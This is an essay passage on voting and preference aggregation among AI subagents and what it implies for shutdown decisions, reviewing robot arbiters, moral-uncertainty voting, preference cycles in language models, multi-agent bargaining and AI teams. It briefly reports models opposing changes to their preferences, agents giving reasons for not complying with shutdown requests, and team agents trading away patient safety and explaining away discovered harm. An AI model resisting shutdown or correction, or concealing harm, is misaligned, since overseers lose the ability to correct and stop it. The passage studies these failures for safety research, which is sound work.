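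*DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, a system for steering mobile robots. Its subagents, called behaviours, each handle one concern, such as avoiding obstacles, following a road or reaching a goal. Every behaviour gives each possible steering command a vote between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplies the votes by the behaviours' weights, adds them up and picks the command with the highest total. Averaging commands, by contrast, would steer the robot into a tree if one behaviour's command was to pass it on the left and another's was to pass it on the right.

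The system drove Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles and other test vehicles. It reached its goals and avoided obstacles when obstacle avoidance had either three quarters or nine tenths of the weight. A majority cycle was impossible because every command got a single total. But a "mode manager" could change the weights during a mission and cancel a behaviour's votes by setting its weight to zero, and a module with that power would not need to control the order of votes.

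A separate rule set the vehicle's speed. Each speed behaviour output the highest speed that met its own safety limit, and the vehicle drove at the lowest of these. A single behaviour could stop the vehicle by outputting zero, regardless of the other outputs. This is median voting with all the fixed ballots at the stopping end of the line, although the designers used it for safe driving and not for shutdown commands.

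### Moral theories as voters

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents in small grid worlds to act on the votes of two moral theories. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. Each theory's votes were weighted by its *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it. In the basic test, a runaway trolley would hit several people unless the agent diverted it towards one person.

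Under their first rule, *Nash voting*, each theory has a budget of votes that it can spend for or against any action. The theories learned to vote tactically. When there was only one decision, each spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. Compromises won only when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face. When a second trolley was coming, the theories saved votes if the first decision mattered little.

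Their second rule, *variance voting*, calculates the votes from what each theory expects to happen, so the theories can't choose them tactically. In situation $s$, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected value of the action's results under that theory, $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i(s,a)$ over all available actions, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of the theory's values. Under this rule, the agents chose compromises and took account of how many people were at risk.

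But, as with other rescaled scores, adding an option that scored badly under both theories could change the choice. Suppose five people are on the track. The utilitarian theory scores diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while the deontological theory scores them at −1 and 0. If $\sigma_i$ comes from this decision alone, both theories' votes differ by 2 between the two actions. Now add a "doomsday" action, which the theories score at −300 and −10. The utilitarian difference shrinks to about 0.03 and the deontological one to 0.22. Diverting the trolley would then win only if the utilitarian theory had nearly 89 percent of the credence. In the trained agents, adding this action also changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

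Like Rosenblatt's arbiter, neither rule can produce a majority cycle in a single decision. But cycles could return if a designer applied variance voting to one pair of options at a time. With only two options, the rescaled values are always +1 and −1, so the rule becomes a weighted majority vote. If the weights were equal, the original three subagents would form their cycle again.

Another test involved two votes in a row. The agent could save the people on the track by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, but first had to lie to his guard. When Ecoffet and Lehman used a standard training method, Q-learning, each theory's estimate of the lie's value assumed that the same theory would also control the next step. The utilitarian theory won the vote to lie and then often lost the vote to push. In those cases the agent lied and saved nobody, an outcome neither theory ranked above doing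 nothing. Training each theory on what the whole agent did next almost eliminated this mistake. A committee that votes on shutdown step by step could similarly start to shut down and then vote to carry on with half its systems off.

Training can also fail to settle on one action. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which choosing either of two actions changes the spread of the theories' values so that the other action wins the next vote, and the agent keeps switching between them. This would leave a shutdown decision unsettled, as a majority cycle would, but it is not a majority cycle because there are only two voters and two actions.

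They rejected random ballots because, over repeated draws, even a theory with very little credence would eventually get to press a disastrous button.

### How often a language model's choices form a circle

Researchers can look for circular preferences in a language model by asking it to choose between two options at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about pairs in both orders and combined the answers. Circular preferences became much rarer as models became more capable. In the largest models, they appeared in less than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were a coin toss.

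Mazeika and colleagues also predicted a model's choices from its internal activity, using a simple formula to estimate a utility for each outcome. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. This fits an agent that rates options on a single scale better than one that compares them by majority vote, although a model may not use all the information that researchers can extract from it.

Greater consistency did not make models more willing to accept correction. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues call this a decline in corrigibility, but they measured what models said they preferred about such futures, not how they responded to a shutdown command.

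Circles are more common when models judge the quality of texts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models as judges of long answers to questions, reports circles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. One reason may be that similar answers are hard to tell apart. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yi Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally less consistent when the models it judged were closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo whatever the gap.

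*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that language models judging pairs of texts were more accurate but less consistent when they wrote out their reasoning. Methods that scored each text separately had almost none of this inconsistency.

Longer lists may not make circular sets of three rarer either. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by having them compare people who needed housing or emergency care. If a judge has one true ranking and makes random errors, the share of circular sets should fall quickly as the list grows, because most pairs are then far apart and easy to judge. In these tests, the share stayed roughly constant. Seven possible responses to a shutdown command form 35 sets of three, so at a constant rate of 5 percent, an average of 1.75 sets would be circular.

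Pokharel and colleagues also found that the Llama model produced the fewest circles on every data set, while the Qwen model gave the most similar rankings when they repeated the process. An engineer therefore has to test both consistency within one set of comparisons and stability between sets.

### Whether several rankings explain the circles

Like the people in Regenwetter and colleagues' analysis, a language model may switch between several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) call this a "parliament of thoughts" in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with independent random errors could not explain the answers, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

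They then fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings. It usually predicted held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

In the statistical model, this "parliament" gives each answer by drawing one ranking at random according to its weight, as under the random ballots Ngo prefers, rather than by majority vote. Any cycle therefore appears only in the totals. Several rankings also don't have to mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in another, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a disagreement between subagents. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

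Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for a mixture of rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. They read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly, before it could write any reasoning. This gave 60 sets of choices, which they tested in three ways:

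| Explanation | Sets that fit |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Any mixture of consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

The models looked far more consistent after Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, although Gemini's choices had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets.

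These findings are compatible. Chawla and colleagues show that several rankings usually predict choices better than one does, but they do not show that several rankings fully explain those choices. Their fitted model also leaves out the order of presentation, so a change caused by order may appear in the model as a separate ranking.

In Wasson and colleagues' tests, reversing the order of the options changed a model's ranking, or where its choices became inconsistent, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one reversal, the violation that Grok had ranked worst became the second least serious. Someone who describes the options to a subagent could therefore influence its vote by choosing which to mention first, even when there are only two.

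### Groups that vote and members who set the agenda

Most tests of voting among language models measure which method gives the most correct answers. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods in groups of three Llama 3 agents that discussed a question before deciding. In the four voting methods, the agents chose among proposed answers. In the three consensus methods, they revised one answer until a majority, two thirds or all of them agreed.

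Voting did better than consensus on reasoning tasks by an average of 13.2 percentage points, but nearly all of that came from two of the three tasks, and the difference on the third was 0.2 points. Consensus did better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points. Approval voting, in which agents could support any number of answers, failed to produce a decision 59 percent of the time because agents often approved every answer. If a vote on shutdown failed this way, the default would apply.

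These results are relevant to whether a committee can recognise a genuine command, since that question has a correct answer, but they are less informative about subagents that have different goals. Kaesberg and colleagues also found that longer discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy in one of the reasoning tasks, so more debate may not help even with factual questions.

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested groups whose members had conflicting goals. A language model played three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One member asked for a plan, another acted as agenda setter and made a single offer, and all three voted. If the offer failed, everyone got the default. In one game, the payoffs were:

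| Plan | Agenda setter | Member making the request | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Setter's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Default | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The vote had to be unanimous, so the member who would have received 33 blocked the offer and everyone got the default. The setter ended up with 41, although it could have proposed the other compromise and probably received 57. Under majority rule, the setter's offer would have passed. It is also the Condorcet winner, so the example involves an agenda setter but no majority cycle.

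Ali ran 60 such games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. When the setter got only a reminder that its offer needed three votes, a plan that benefited everyone passed in 6 games. When it also saw how many members would gain from each plan, such a plan passed in 31 games. The members' payoffs and the voting rule were the same, so the information given to the setter changed the group's decisions. Even with the counts, the setter proposed a plan that helped everyone only about as often as a random choice among the four plans.

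In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at one member's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Members could use a veto to block bad offers but not to bring good ones to a vote. If an agent's default is CONTINUE and its subagents must agree unanimously to change it, an inept agenda setter could keep the agent running even when there is a plan to stop that all of them would accept.

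A designer might ask another language model to combine the subagents' preferences instead of counting votes. That model would then choose the rule as well as the result. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports that, when nobody specified a rule, 95.5 percent of GPT's choices for a group fitted an additive rule, compared with 59.2 percent of Qwen's and 43.9 percent of Claude's. Repeating the same abstract question changed the choice in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20.4 percent for Claude. A model used this way could therefore reach different decisions about shutting down an agent when given the same preferences twice.

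### Why teams checked less than single agents

A team can also fail because nobody raises safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

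Teams generally gave up more safety to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so the gap did not always grow with capability.

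Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Programmers who each had one part to write were less likely to test the complete system, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those who did discover this were more likely to leave the problem to others or explain it away.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours:

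| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the programmers more cautious, though it did not lead to more testing. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

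The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

These teams did not vote, so the experiment provides no evidence about majority cycles. The results still suggest that a designer should make one subagent responsible for putting a shutdown command on the agenda and checking that the agent has really stopped. That subagent would need the power to act on what it finds, and could misuse that power if its own goals were wrong.

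### What a test of voting on shutdown would measure

No published experiment appears to put a shutdown command to a vote among agents or subagents. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is a possible starting point, although each agent in it decides alone. It inserts shutdown requests into recorded tasks, using six scenarios that resemble real interruptions, and lets the agent check whether a request is genuine before responding. The reasons agents give for not complying include putting the task first.

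An experimenter could give the same interruptions to three modules with different jobs and have them vote on STOP, FINISH and CONTINUE. Before the vote, the experimenter would ask each module about every pair of options, in both orders and several times. The answers would show how often the modules' preferences form a majority cycle and how often a single module is inconsistent. If cycles were as common as among random rankings, 5.6 percent, the experimenter could estimate their rate to within about 3 percentage points using 200 independent interruptions.

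The experimenter could then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Order of votes | The three possible orders, with repeats of each | Whether the agenda decides if the agent stops |
| Agenda setter | Each module in turn | Which faction gains from making the proposals |
| Information about other ballots | Votes with and without it | Whether modules misreport their preferences |
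| Default | STOP or CONTINUE | What happens when no proposal passes |
| Voting rule | Majority, unanimity or one module deciding | Whether another rule makes shutdown more reliable |

Each order needs repeated runs because language models can answer the same question differently. If results vary as much between repeats of one order as between different orders, the experiment has not shown agenda control. The instructions also matter, so a shutdown test could compare prompts that present voting as sincere, strategic, civic or expert, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do. This would help separate misreporting that the instructions encourage from misreporting that modules try without encouragement.

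Testing an ordinary trained network would be harder, because researchers would first have to find parts of it with lasting preferences about shutdown. They could then strengthen one part's preference for STOP without changing how that part ranks the options. If the network multiplies its parts' probabilities together, as in the model of Lee and colleagues, STOP should become more likely. If it holds pairwise majority votes and the parts vote sincerely, the outcome should change only if the part's ranking changes and its vote is decisive.
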